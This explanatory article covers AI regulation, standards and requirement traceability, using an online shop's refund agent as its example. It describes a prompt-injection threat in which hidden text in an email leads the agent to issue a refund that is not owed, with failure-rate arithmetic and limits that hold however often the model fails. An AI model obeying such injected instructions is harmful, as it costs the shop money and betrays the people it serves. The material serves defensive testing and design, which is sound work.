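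The AI Act also narrows the information gap between the model developer and the shop. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. The documentation must cover the model's capabilities and limitations, its intended tasks and the technical means of integrating it, but it need not include the results of attacks on agents like the shop's.

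### The EU's requirements for high-risk systems

If the shop adds instalment payments and has the agent check customers' credit, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it rents the model. Once the high-risk rules apply, the Act will require most of what the three documents contain, though it arranges the material differently.

Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires a documented risk management system that continues throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. Before release, it must test the AI system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set in advance. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both from each hazard and overall.

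Article 9's requirements amount to a threat model and the core of an evaluation methodology, but they cover only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. T2, in which someone poses as a customer and learns that customer's address, would belong in the file. The shop could leave out T3, the attack its owners worry about most, and still comply, because T3 ends with the shop losing its own money.

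The provider also chooses the method. Article 9 doesn't require a data-flow diagram, a list of trust boundaries or a record of who can write to each input, and it doesn't set any thresholds. A provider that tolerated one wrong credit decision in ten would have set a threshold in advance, but would struggle to defend it as appropriate to the system's purpose.

The nearest thing to a compliance matrix is the technical documentation. Article 11 requires the provider to prepare it before release, keep it up to date and write it so that it demonstrates compliance. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

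- the system's purpose, its version and how it relates to earlier versions
- the architecture, and any pre-trained models or tools from third parties
- the human oversight the system needs
- the test procedures, data and metrics, with test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the cybersecurity measures
- the harmonised standards the provider applied, or a description of what it did instead

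The requirement for signed and dated reports is strong because it connects each result to a person who can answer for it. The entry on cybersecurity is only the phrase "cybersecurity measures put in place". Annex IV also doesn't require a link from each requirement to its test, so a provider could submit every item on the list without anyone being able to find the test for a particular requirement. A compliance matrix would be the obvious solution, and a regulator would probably welcome one. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to provide.

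Article 15 contains requirements to put in the matrix. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter what it does by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Article 15 lists attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but its general wording seems to cover hidden text that changes an agent's behaviour.

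A tester can't easily test for "appropriate" until somebody turns it into a number. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article and in the corresponding one for general-purpose models. The shop would have to write its own requirement, for example that the agent misjudges no more than a stated share of test applications, and explain why that share is low enough.

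The shop depends on its supplier for some of this material. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule, so the shop would have more leverage than it does today.

### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit checks, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law. According to its recitals, the date moved because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were not yet in place.

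Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after it. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. An instalment agent that the shop released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for some time.

It is hard to tell how long this applies. The recital on this point describes individual units of the same type and model, which suits a machine better than an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months. It would be safer for the shop to assume that a new model behind the same tools is a new design, because it can change every behaviour that the shop tested. The shop might still argue that the design is the same.

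The delay matters because the standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow one are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

The first one, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, which is how a company organises its work, and a company with excellent procedures for approving test plans can still approve a bad one. The standard therefore changes rather little for someone testing an agent, although *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the announcement from CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that wrote it, claims that it "changes everything".

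The risk management standard would be more useful here, but it was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to the national standards bodies for comment. The trustworthiness framework is also unfinished, according to a list from Luxembourg's government quality portal, Portail Qualité. A provider that starts now must work from the articles themselves and may have to rearrange its documents later.

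### The model report in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter for developers of models with systemic risk. The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it have been binding since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers may rely on the code to show that they comply, but unlike a harmonised standard, it creates no presumption of conformity, according to the Omnibus.

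A developer that signs the chapter has to send the EU's AI Office a model report when it releases the model. The report describes the model and its intended behavior, the systemic risks the developer identified, the evaluations it ran and the safeguards it chose. The developer also has to justify the release by explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, how much safety margin there is, and what could invalidate this justification.

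That last item is unusual and worth copying. The shop's entry for T3 already lists changes that trigger a review, and the release decision could have a similar list that also includes fraud above a certain level. Writing these conditions down before release gives someone a reason to reopen the decision when one occurs.

The model report is the closest thing in EU AI law to a safety case. It is of limited use to the shop because it covers society-wide risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and because the full version goes to the regulator. The shop will see a published summary at most.

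A company that sells both a general-purpose model and an agent built on it can face the same regulator for both. The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to certain systems from model developers and gave it powers to inspect premises, examine records and order a company to keep its documents. The Office can also fine a company for supplying incomplete or misleading information, so a missing test log could itself become a legal problem.

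### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this roughly as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

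Under SB 53, the framework amounts to a threat model for catastrophes plus an outline of the evaluation methodology, and the transparency report summarises the evidence. The law contains nothing like a compliance matrix. A refund agent that lost 60,000 euros a day would be a disaster for the shop but would fall outside the law's scope.

The law has been in force for most of a year, but its demands are not yet settled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing it, still discusses which companies should be subject to such rules, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information. The level of detail matters most of the three, because it determines whether a framework is a methodology that an outsider could check or only a short statement of intentions.

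Under the law, the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify the claims. Verification needs more work. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The writers have inside knowledge of the subject, but they are also not fully detached from it. One has since joined the same Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

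New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Audits may improve traceability more than another publication duty would, because an auditor will want to see the proof behind each published commitment. A company that has kept a record linking each commitment to its proof can produce that proof quickly.

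### Voluntary standards

Builders who want to assess their work against an outside standard can choose a voluntary one. Four are often mentioned, but one of them doesn't yet exist in the form agent builders need.

NIST maintains a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies have to use and many companies adopt by choice. A control overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. "Super intelligence" is the new federal term for AI, and the project is otherwise unchanged.

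The page offers only two documents, a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI from January 2026. It has no overlay for agents, even in draft, so a vendor who claims to comply with one needs to explain what that claim means. When the overlays are published, they should help fill the control column of the matrix. They focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they will probably help more with leaked addresses than with an agent that misunderstands a customer's complaint.

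ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To get a certificate, an organisation has to assess its risks, choose controls and write a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls, with the 38 in the standard's Annex A as a reference list. The shop, for example, could exclude some of the controls on training data because it trains no model.

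The Statement of Applicability is useful because organisations must record in it why they excluded a control. But it covers only part of what a compliance matrix does, since it need not link controls to test results for a specific version of the agent. The certificate applies to the organisation's management system, so a certified company can still release an agent that issues a refund twice whenever the refund tool times out.

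The AI Controls Matrix, from an industry association called the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), is a catalogue of 243 control objectives in 18 areas. Most usefully for the shop, it assigns responsibility for controls among model providers, application providers, customers and others. The shop can use this to see which rows it must fill in itself and which need evidence from its supplier. It still has to write its own requirements, such as the 200-euro limit, because no general catalogue contains them.

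AIUC-1 is the only one of the four written for agents. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, it has six groups of safeguards, with outside tests every quarter and a new certificate every year. The newsletter puts the total at more than 50 safeguards, but its figures for the groups add up to 45. The safeguards that apply depend on what the agent can do, so fewer apply to an agent that only writes text than to one that calls tools.

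Several safeguards closely match the refund agent's threats. One covers keeping one customer's data from reaching another, the harm in T2. Others call for tests against prompt injection, as in T3, and for limits on unsafe tool calls, which outsiders then test. Another covers checking the model supplier, and one requires a named person to approve significant changes with supporting evidence.

Both the standard and the newsletter's description of it come from interested parties. The standard's publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also sells insurance for agents. An insurer has good reason to want tests that predict losses, because it pays for those losses, but it also gains when more companies seek certificates and insurance. The newsletter's author had recently joined the standard's consortium. Neither fact makes the safeguards wrong, but a buyer should ask for the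 test reports behind a certificate and check whether the tested agent had the same tools and permissions as the one on sale.

Resilient Cyber also claims that the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's general AI framework never mention agentic AI. That stopped being true of the AI Act in July 2026, when the Omnibus added an annex that names agentic AI. The mention has very little effect because it appears only in a list of codes that assessment bodies use to state which kinds of system they are competent to assess. The newsletter is still right in its broader complaint that general standards rarely deal with what happens when software can act.

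### The FDA's guidance on medical devices

None of these instruments clearly requires that each threat be linked to a test. The best example to follow is guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Its guidance on cybersecurity in premarket submissions, finalised in 2023 and revised since, recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model of the whole device system, a cybersecurity risk assessment, architecture diagrams and test reports. It also recommends that they show how the threat model, risk assessment, list of software components and tests trace to one another.

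Under the testing section, manufacturers should show that the device meets each security requirement and that its controls work against the threats in the threat model. They should also look for known vulnerabilities and have a penetration test done. The penetration test report should cover who the testers were, how independent they were, how long they had and what they found.

Like the shop with T3, manufacturers can't reliably estimate the probability of an attack from past data, so under the guidance they assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness.

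The guidance isn't binding, but a US statute requires makers of connected devices to show reasonable assurance that their products are secure, and the FDA can refuse an incomplete submission. A manufacturer who ignores the guidance therefore needs another good way to show that assurance. The EU's check on the shop's credit-checking agent would be weaker, because for most Annex III uses, including this one, the provider assesses its own compliance and no outsider has to read the file before release.

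The comparison is limited because the guidance deals with security, and manufacturers handle ordinary safety failures through a separate process, whereas the shop's threat model covers both. Device software also tends to change less often than a rented model, so its links need less upkeep. But the shop can easily copy the central idea by numbering its threats and requirements and putting those numbers on every test, so that anyone can trace T3 to R7 and R8 and then to the results.

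### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Binding force | Document demanded, in substance | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 11 and 15 | Binding on providers of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Threat model, evaluation methodology and evidence file | Medium: a full list of contents, but no thresholds and no required links |
| EN 18286 | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity since 14 October 2026 | Quality management procedures | Low for testing a particular agent |
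| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary, backed by binding duties on developers of the largest models | Model report, close to a safety case | High, for systemic risks only |
| California SB 53 | Binding on frontier developers since 1 January 2026, with the main duties on large ones | Published risk framework and a transparency report for each model | Unsettled |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding on large frontier developers from 1 January 2027 | Published risk framework and incident reports | Similar to California |
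| Illinois SB 315 | Binding on frontier developers, with audits from 2028 | Risk framework, plus records that an auditor can check | Similar to California, with more checking |
| NIST control overlays for agents | Voluntary for companies; no agent volume listed as of 20 October 2026 | Controls for the compliance matrix | None yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Risk assessment and Statement of Applicability | Medium for controls, low for tests |
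| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Voluntary | Controls for the compliance matrix, divided by role | High for controls, with no limits specific to one agent |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary, with quarterly tests and a yearly certificate | Controls and outside test results for agents | High |
| FDA premarket cybersecurity guidance | Non-binding, but backed by a statute; medical devices only | Threat model, risk assessment and tests, with traceability between them | High |

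## The compliance matrix and the requirements in it

Threat T3 in the threat model is that text hidden in an email makes the agent issue a refund that is not owed. Its entry refers to two requirements, R7 and R8, which nobody has written yet. Each gets a row in the compliance matrix. The wording of the requirement is the hardest cell to fill, and the test, the acceptance criterion and the evidence all depend on it.

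### Writing a requirement that someone can test

A first draft of the requirement for T3 might read, "Refunds should be processed securely and prompt injection should be prevented." This is hard to test. It contains two duties, so a single test result can't show whether both are met. Both verbs are passive, so it is unclear whether the model, the refund tool or an employee has to act. "Securely" could mean many things, and "prevented" seems to mean that no attack ever succeeds, which nobody can demonstrate for a language model.

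A testable requirement states one duty, the specific condition under which it applies, and a measurable result. Most requirements for the refund agent follow the pattern "When X happens, this part of the system must (or must never) do Y."

A team can be too fussy about the wording of requirements. Researchers who study requirements increasingly count a flaw in wording as a defect only if it makes later work worse. The team can settle most arguments over wording the same way. If two testers would write the same test from either version, the difference doesn't matter.

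Sometimes it matters a great deal. The shop's policy left open whether the 200-euro limit applies per payment, per order or per customer. Suppose the shop chooses this wording:

**R1.** The refund tool must reject any payment that would bring the total refunded on one order above 200 euros, unless an employee has approved the payment.

R1's limit applies to each order, so it also prevents the agent from splitting a refund to avoid approval (T7). A limit on each payment could have passed all its tests without preventing T7.

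Legal clauses need more work because they usually contain several duties. Under EU consumer law, a customer who withdraws from an online purchase in time is owed a refund, and the shop must normally pay it by the same means of payment that the customer used. The first duty leads to another requirement:

**R2.** When a customer writes that they no longer want an order they received within the last 14 days, the agent must start the return or pass the case to an employee.

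Someone with legal training has to check what R2 leaves out. The right doesn't cover personalised goods, for instance, so the shop may refuse to take back an engraved ring. Customers also don't have to use the word "withdraw", so the test emails should include messages like "these shoes aren't for me".

### Hard limits and failure rates

Some requirements are hard limits, which ordinary code outside the model can enforce every time. Others depend on the model's judgement, so the shop can only set a maximum failure rate for them.

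The shop can tell which kind it is dealing with by asking whether code could decide it from data that an attacker can't write. For example, code can check where a refund is going because the payment company's records show which account paid for the order, but it can't check whether a vase arrived broken because no record shows that.

The first requirement from T3 is a hard limit:

**R7.** When the agent issues a refund, the payment service must send the money only to the account that paid for the order.

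R7 turns assumption A1 from the threat model into something the shop has to prove. It also covers the second duty from consumer law.

R7 doesn't stop a thief from buying something and trying to get the money back while keeping the goods. The refund tool's check for a logged return or a lost parcel makes this harder, but it only confirms that something came back. Hidden text could still persuade the agent to refund a whole order when the customer returned one item out of three. The shop could write code for that case too, and every such check leaves less for the model to get wrong. For whatever remains, the shop needs a failure rate:

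**R8.** When an email contains hidden instructions to issue a refund, the agent must not issue a refund that is not owed in more than 1% of attempts.

Several words in R8 need definitions. An attempt is one hostile email that the agent handles until the case closes. A refund is "not owed" if the policy and the shop's records don't support it, so someone must work out the correct refund for each test email beforehand. "Hidden" is too narrow, because a visible instruction could work just as well. The shop should either define "hidden" to include any text made to look like an instruction from the shop, or add a separate requirement for visible instructions.

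The 1% also needs a reason. If each hostile email leads to at most one payment of up to 200 euros, a 1% failure rate costs the shop at most 2 euros per email on average. The shop may accept that loss, but an attacker who can send emails for almost nothing gains the same amount, so R8 alone doesn't make the attack unprofitable.

The two kinds of requirement need different failure limits. If the shop allowed R7 a 1% failure rate, it would be tolerating a bug that an engineer could fix. A limit of zero failures would not work for R8, because no finite number of tests could prove that the system meets it.

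R2 is difficult to meet because a model that is right 99% of the time still doesn't comply with the law. The shop can address this by having the harness check the delivery date and hold any refusal within the 14 days until an employee has read it. The model can still make mistakes, but it can't turn a customer away on its own during that period.

### Why R8 needs a hard limit beside it

A failure rate of 1% sounds low, but by the threat model's formula for repeated, independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 500 hostile emails succeeds is

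1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993, or 99.3%.

The shop should therefore expect a determined attacker to succeed. On average, 5 of the 500 emails would work and cost the shop up to 1,000 euros.

Tightening R8 to 0.1% per attempt would still leave a 39% chance that at least one of 500 emails succeeds. To reduce that chance to 1%, the shop would need a failure rate of about 1 in 50,000 attempts, and confirming that rate would take far more test emails than a shop could write and judge.

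Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker will reuse a wording that works. The average of 5 successes therefore means very little, and the loss depends on how fast the agent can make payments.

So the shop needs a limit on the damage that holds however often the model fails. R7 helps with this, because it forces attackers to use orders they have paid for themselves, but it doesn't limit the total. The daily cap proposed in the threat model does:

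**R9.** The refund tool must reject any payment that would bring the day's automatic refunds above 2,000 euros, unless an employee has approved it.

If ordinary refunds exceed the 2,000-euro cap on a busy day, honest customers will have to wait for an employee. An attacker could also cause this delay by using up the cap on purpose. The shop should look at last year's refunds before setting the cap. It should also add R9 to the entry for T3, which so far lists only R7 and R8.

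### The matrix column by column

A real matrix has one row for each requirement. The table below swaps the rows and columns so that the matrix's 11 columns fit on a page. It shows the entries for R7 and R8 before testing.

| Column | R7 | R8 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | R7, wording 1 | R8, wording 1 |
| Source | T3, A1, EU consumer law on refunds | T3 |
| Requirement | When the agent issues a refund, the payment service must send the money only to the account that paid for the order | When an email contains hidden instructions to issue a refund, the agent must issue a refund that is not owed in at most 1% of attempts |
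| Control | The payment service rejects any other destination | Email filter, instructions to the model, and the refund tool's check for a logged return or a lost parcel |
| Owner | Payments engineer | Harness developer |
| Test | Direct refund calls that name another account | Hostile emails through the complete agent, as the evaluation methodology specifies |
| Acceptance criterion | No money reaches another account in any call | At most 1% of attempts end in a refund that is not owed |
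| Evidence | To collect: the payment service's responses and its settings | To collect: payment records and run logs |
| Version | Refund agent 1.0 | Refund agent 1.0 |
| Status | Not tested | Not tested |
| Exception | If the original account is closed, an employee pays by another route. The head of customer service approved this for six months | None |

The shop should never change a requirement's identifier or reuse it for another requirement, even after deleting the row, because old test reports will still refer to it. The wording can change, so each wording needs its own number. If the shop tightened R8 from 1% to 0.5%, a report showing 0.8% would support wording 1 but contradict wording 2.

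The source column can list several sources for a requirement. An empty cell is a warning sign, because nobody can tell whether a requirement is safe to drop without knowing why it exists.

A control works every day after release, and a test checks whether the control works. People often confuse the two. For example, a row that lists "email filter" as both the control and the test has no test. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework that takes a banking agent as its example, has separate columns for tests before release or change, controls at runtime, and evidence.

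The owner is accountable for the control. The owner of R7 is the payments engineer, even though another company runs the payment service, because somebody at the shop has to notice if that company changes its settings.

The acceptance criterion for R8 covers payments, not what the agent writes, for the same reason that the testers check the payment records. *AI-GRACE* likewise warns that a model's safe responses don't show that it uses its tools safely.

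An exception is permission from a named person to depart from a requirement for a stated time. R7 has one because some customers will have closed their bank accounts. It should expire, since a permanent exception is a change to the requirement and belongs in its wording.

### Met, partly met, not applicable and not tested

The status column is the one that busy people read, so the shop has to define its values strictly.

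**Met** means the result reached the acceptance criterion on the version named in the row, and the evidence is on file. An engineer's confidence that the control works doesn't count as evidence.

**Partly met** means that some of the conditions in the requirement have passed and others haven't yet. If R7 has passed with card payments but hasn't been tested with bank transfers, it is partly met, and the cell should name what is missing. The label is easy to abuse when a system comes close to meeting a requirement. If hidden instructions succeed in 3% of attempts, R8 is **not met**, even though most attempts fail. The matrix should include "not met" as a fifth value.

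**Not applicable** means the condition can't arise in this system. For example, a requirement on messages between agents doesn't apply to the refund agent, because it works alone. The cell needs a reason and the name of whoever agreed to it.

**Not tested** means that nobody knows. It tends to drift towards "probably fine" in people's minds, especially when the release date is near.

An area that doesn't apply is also different from one the testers chose to leave out. OWASP's *Implementation Guide*, written for software that automatically attacks systems to find their weaknesses, recommends a coverage matrix that marks each area as tested, partially tested or excluded and explains each exclusion. Readers can then judge the risk from whatever the testers skipped. In the shop's matrix, an excluded area should stay "not tested", with the reason beside it.

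Summarizing the statuses as a single percentage can mislead. Suppose a matrix has 20 rows, of which 12 are met, 2 are partly met, 2 are not tested and 4 are not applicable. The shop could report 60% compliance (12 of 20), 75% if it leaves out the rows that don't apply (12 of 16), or 80% if it counts those rows as met (16 of 20). The executive who signs can't tell from any of these figures whether R8 is one of the two untested rows. A list of every row that isn't met would be more useful.

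### Following the links in both directions

The links are many-to-many. T3 leads to three requirements, and R7 comes from a threat, an assumption and a law. In *AI-GRACE*, the tests of the banking agent's payment connection trace to three risks.

Microsoft's *OWASP ASI Policy Mapping* shows the same pattern on a larger scale. It links each rule in a set of ready-made agent policies to one or more OWASP risks and to the software component that enforces it. Several rules against different forms of prompt injection are all linked to the first risk, goal hijacking. If a company switched off one of these rules, the risk would still appear to have a rule against it.

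A coverage check follows the links from each end. Going forwards, the shop takes every threat and every legal duty and looks for a requirement and a test. Going backwards, it takes every test and looks for the requirement it supports. Here is part of such a check for the refund agent:

| Source | Requirement | Test | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy, T7 | R1, the 200-euro limit per order | Direct calls above and below the limit | Complete |
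| T6, a timeout leads to a second payment | R6, the refund tool pays each refund once | None | Requirement without a test |
| T8, an overworked employee approves everything | None | None | Threat without a requirement or a test |
| None | None | Scoring replies for politeness | Test without a requirement |

The gap at T8 is typical because engineers find it easier to write requirements for software than for tired employees. A requirement could limit how many refunds each employee decides per hour.

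The politeness test may be a waste of money, or it may reflect a requirement that everyone took for granted. If the shop would refuse to release a rude agent, it should write that requirement down. Otherwise it should drop the test.

Mirto and colleagues want reviewers to be able to follow the links from each claim back to the hazard that motivated it, and they want a claim to become invalid when any of those links changes. For the shop, editing the email filter therefore puts R8 back to "not tested". That is annoying in the week before a release, and people will be tempted to leave the old status in place.

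### What gaps look like in practice

Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, studied gaps of this kind in conventional software. He sorted them into missing, superfluous and wrong links, and described a program that searches for them. He used it to compare four safety-related projects with guidelines for aviation, automotive and space software. He compared some projects with more than one guideline, for a total of eight comparisons.

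In every comparison, entire kinds of link were missing. One project, measured against the aviation guideline DO-178B, lacked seven kinds, which accounted for 3,480 missing links. Among the kinds it did have, only eight links were missing. So the project's staff had been fairly careful with the links they knew about, but had never created most of the others. The shop should therefore check that its matrix has all the columns it needs before it looks for empty cells, because a missing column, such as one for assumptions, leaves no empty cells to find.

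Rempel also describes an earlier analysis of traceability in submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration. Almost all had serious deficiencies, including missing and redundant links, and the reasons for individual links were very hard to understand. This makes the FDA's guidance a somewhat weaker example to follow, because manufacturers got the links wrong even though they knew a regulator would read their files.

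### Giving reasons for the links

A cross in a table shows that somebody believes two things are connected, but not why, or whether the connection is strong enough. Microsoft's table links one rule for healthcare agents to goal hijacking, although the rule's name suggests that it concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. There may be a good reason for the link, but an auditor would have to guess it.

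The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls, deal with this by requiring a rationale. The developer lists the threats, policies and assumptions, sets security objectives that respond to them, and then chooses requirements that achieve the objectives. One table links the objectives to the threats, policies and assumptions, another links the requirements to the objectives, and a written argument accompanies each table.

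The evaluators check that every threat has an objective and that every objective has a reason to exist. A program could do both checks. The evaluators also have to judge whether the argument shows that a product achieving all the objectives linked to a threat would remove the threat or reduce it far enough.

The shop doesn't need a separate layer of objectives for an agent with four tools, but it can borrow the written argument. For T3, it might read:

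R7 prevents refunds to third parties' accounts, so an attacker can profit only from orders they have paid for. R8 keeps the success rate of a single hostile email low. Neither prevents repeated attempts, so R9 limits the loss to 2,000 euros a day until an employee checks the payments. The shop accepts losses below that limit.

Writing this takes ten minutes and is the best way to find a missing requirement. If the shop had stopped at R7 and R8, it could not have finished the third sentence. The last sentence also gives the executive something specific to accept or refuse.

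The Common Criteria were designed for products that stay the same during evaluation. A full evaluation would be slow and expensive for an agent whose supplier may replace the model several times a year, so most builders will probably keep no more than the short version up to date.

### Crosswalks and what they lose

Suppose the shop has organised its matrix around AIUC-1, the certifiable standard for agents, and an insurer asks how the shop deals with the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Instead of starting again, the shop can reuse its rows with a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one standard to those of another.

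OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) already provides a crosswalk that maps the requirements of AIUC-1 to the ten OWASP risks, in both directions. It is a slightly unusual crosswalk because it pairs actions to take with things that could go wrong.

Its gap analysis may be more useful than the matches. It identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, with particular attention to agent identity, runtime containment, architectural monitoring, supply-chain attestation and schema controls. Two of these matter directly to the refund agent. Agent identity covers its own account and separate credentials, and schema controls check that each call to the refund tool has the proper form. The shop should keep its own rows for both, even if it gets an AIUC-1 certificate.

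Any crosswalk loses information. A match may mean that two requirements are identical, that one includes the other, or that they only overlap, and a table of pairs doesn't show which. The table also leaves out details. For example, R8 would match a requirement to test for prompt injection, but so would the rule of a company that tried five hostile emails and set no limit on failures.

The losses grow when people chain crosswalks together. R7 restricts what the refund tool can do, so it could reasonably match a standard's requirement to limit unsafe tool calls. That requirement could match the OWASP risk of tool misuse, which loosely includes T6, the second payment after a timeout. Each step is defensible, but R7 does nothing to prevent T6, because both payments would go to the correct account.

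A crosswalk also can't reveal anything that both documents leave out. The OWASP list has no clear heading for T1, the customer who lies about a missing parcel, so a crosswalk between AIUC-1 and that list would never show T1 as a gap.

The shop can keep most of the benefit by adding two columns to any crosswalk, one for the type of match and one for what the match doesn't cover. It should always test against the wording of its own requirements. If R8 passes, the shop can report that result under both standards, but a certificate under either standard doesn't show that R8 has passed.

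### A published set of requirements to learn from

Few published standards for agents have requirements numbered finely enough to go straight into a matrix. OWASP's *APTS* does, but it covers only autonomous penetration testing platforms, which look for weaknesses in a client's network by attacking it with the client's permission. An agent of this kind might attack the wrong company if it fails, which is more serious than the refund agent losing some money, as it might.

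The standard has 173 requirements in 8 domains, including scope enforcement, human oversight, auditability and resistance to manipulation. The requirements are grouped into three cumulative tiers, so a buyer can ask for a tier instead of negotiating each requirement. The first tier has 72 requirements, the second brings the total to 157, and the third adds the last 16, for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous operations. An appendix lists ten advisory practices that don't count towards any tier, so a supplier can't use them to make up for a missing requirement.

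The identifiers are worth copying because they can include the version of the standard. The first requirement on scope is APTS-SE-001, and a contract can cite it as APTS-v0.1.0-SE-001. If a later version changes the requirement, the citation still identifies the text the parties agreed to.

For the evidence column, OWASP's *Evidence Request Checklist* lists sample documents that a customer can request from the operator of such a platform. The customer then checks whether the documents are complete, current and consistent with one another. For example, if the shop's run log for R8 shows 400 emails but the payment records cover only 380, somebody needs to account for the other 20 before anyone calculates a percentage.

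The standard also has a template that companies can use to document their conformance for customers, but it has no certification body and requires no outside audit. Companies may assess themselves, so a company could claim to meet all 173 requirements without anyone else having checked. Astra Security, which sells a platform of this kind, says it co-led the work on the standard. People who build these systems probably know best how they fail, so a vendor's involvement doesn't make the requirements bad, but it is a reason to ask who did the assessment.

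The shop can't adopt the standard as it stands, because most of the requirements concern attacks on networks. It could sensibly check the 23 requirements on resisting manipulation, which include prompt injection, for rows it has missed.

### Machine-readable matrices

A spreadsheet is fine for one agent with 20 requirements. With ten agents and several standards, people stop checking the links by hand, and it becomes worth storing the matrix in a form that a program can read.

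The simplest version is a structured list. OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) is available as a file in which each requirement has an identifier, a domain, a tier, a classification such as "MUST" and a title. A company could import the file and use a program to find which identifiers are missing from its own matrix. After an update, the program could also list any new requirements.

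NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) goes much further, defining standard formats for the documents in a security assessment. A catalogue holds the controls, and a profile selects and adjusts the ones that apply. A system security plan describes how a particular system implements them. Separate formats cover the assessment plan, the assessment results, and the plan for fixing whatever failed. Because the documents refer to one another by identifier, a program can follow a control from the catalogue to its latest result.

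The columns of the shop's matrix would be split across these documents, with the control and its owner in the security plan, the test in the assessment plan, and the evidence and outcome in the results. R7 would fit easily, but R8 would fit less well because OSCAL was developed around security controls that an assessor finds satisfied or not satisfied, and the shop needs to record a rate and the number of attempts it is based on. The shop could store these as extra properties, but another company's tools might not be able to interpret them.

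A program can do the boring checks that people skip, such as flagging a requirement without a test, a requirement marked "met" without a supporting file, an exception past its expiry date, or a result for version 0.9 in a row about version 1.0. A person still has to decide whether 1% is a sensible limit. For the shop, a spreadsheet and a short script would handle most of these checks, and OSCAL is worth the trouble mainly when a customer or regulator asks for it.

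### Whether traceability helps

All this upkeep takes time, and the best evidence of its benefits is a controlled experiment by Mäder and Egyed (2015), *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*. In the experiment, 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks from two software projects, with traceability links for half of the tasks and without them for the other half. With the links, they were on average 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions.

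These effects are large, and the design is well suited to showing that the links caused them. But the participants sketched their solutions on paper, which tests how well they found the right place to make a change and leaves out most of the rest of the job. The 24% also refers only to time spent on the tasks, so a company would have to weigh it against the work of creating and maintaining the links.

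In *The benefits of traceability during software implementation*, Mäder (2015) summarises a second study, conducted with Rempel, of finished software from medium-sized and large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how well the existing links supported a given development activity and compared this with the number of defects. Components with more complete links tended to have fewer defects. The relationship was statistically significant, but the summary does not report its size.

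Mäder concludes that traceability affects the defect rate. The evidence is weaker than in the experiment because nobody assigned the links at random. Careful developers probably keep better links and also make fewer mistakes, so the effect of their care would be attributed to the links.

The effects of missing links are less well measured, but *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), by researchers from the Blekinge Institute of Technology, describes how an investigation of quality at a large telecommunications company failed because the company's documents lacked the links the researchers needed. Without links between requirements and test cases, a company also can't measure what share of its promises it has tested.

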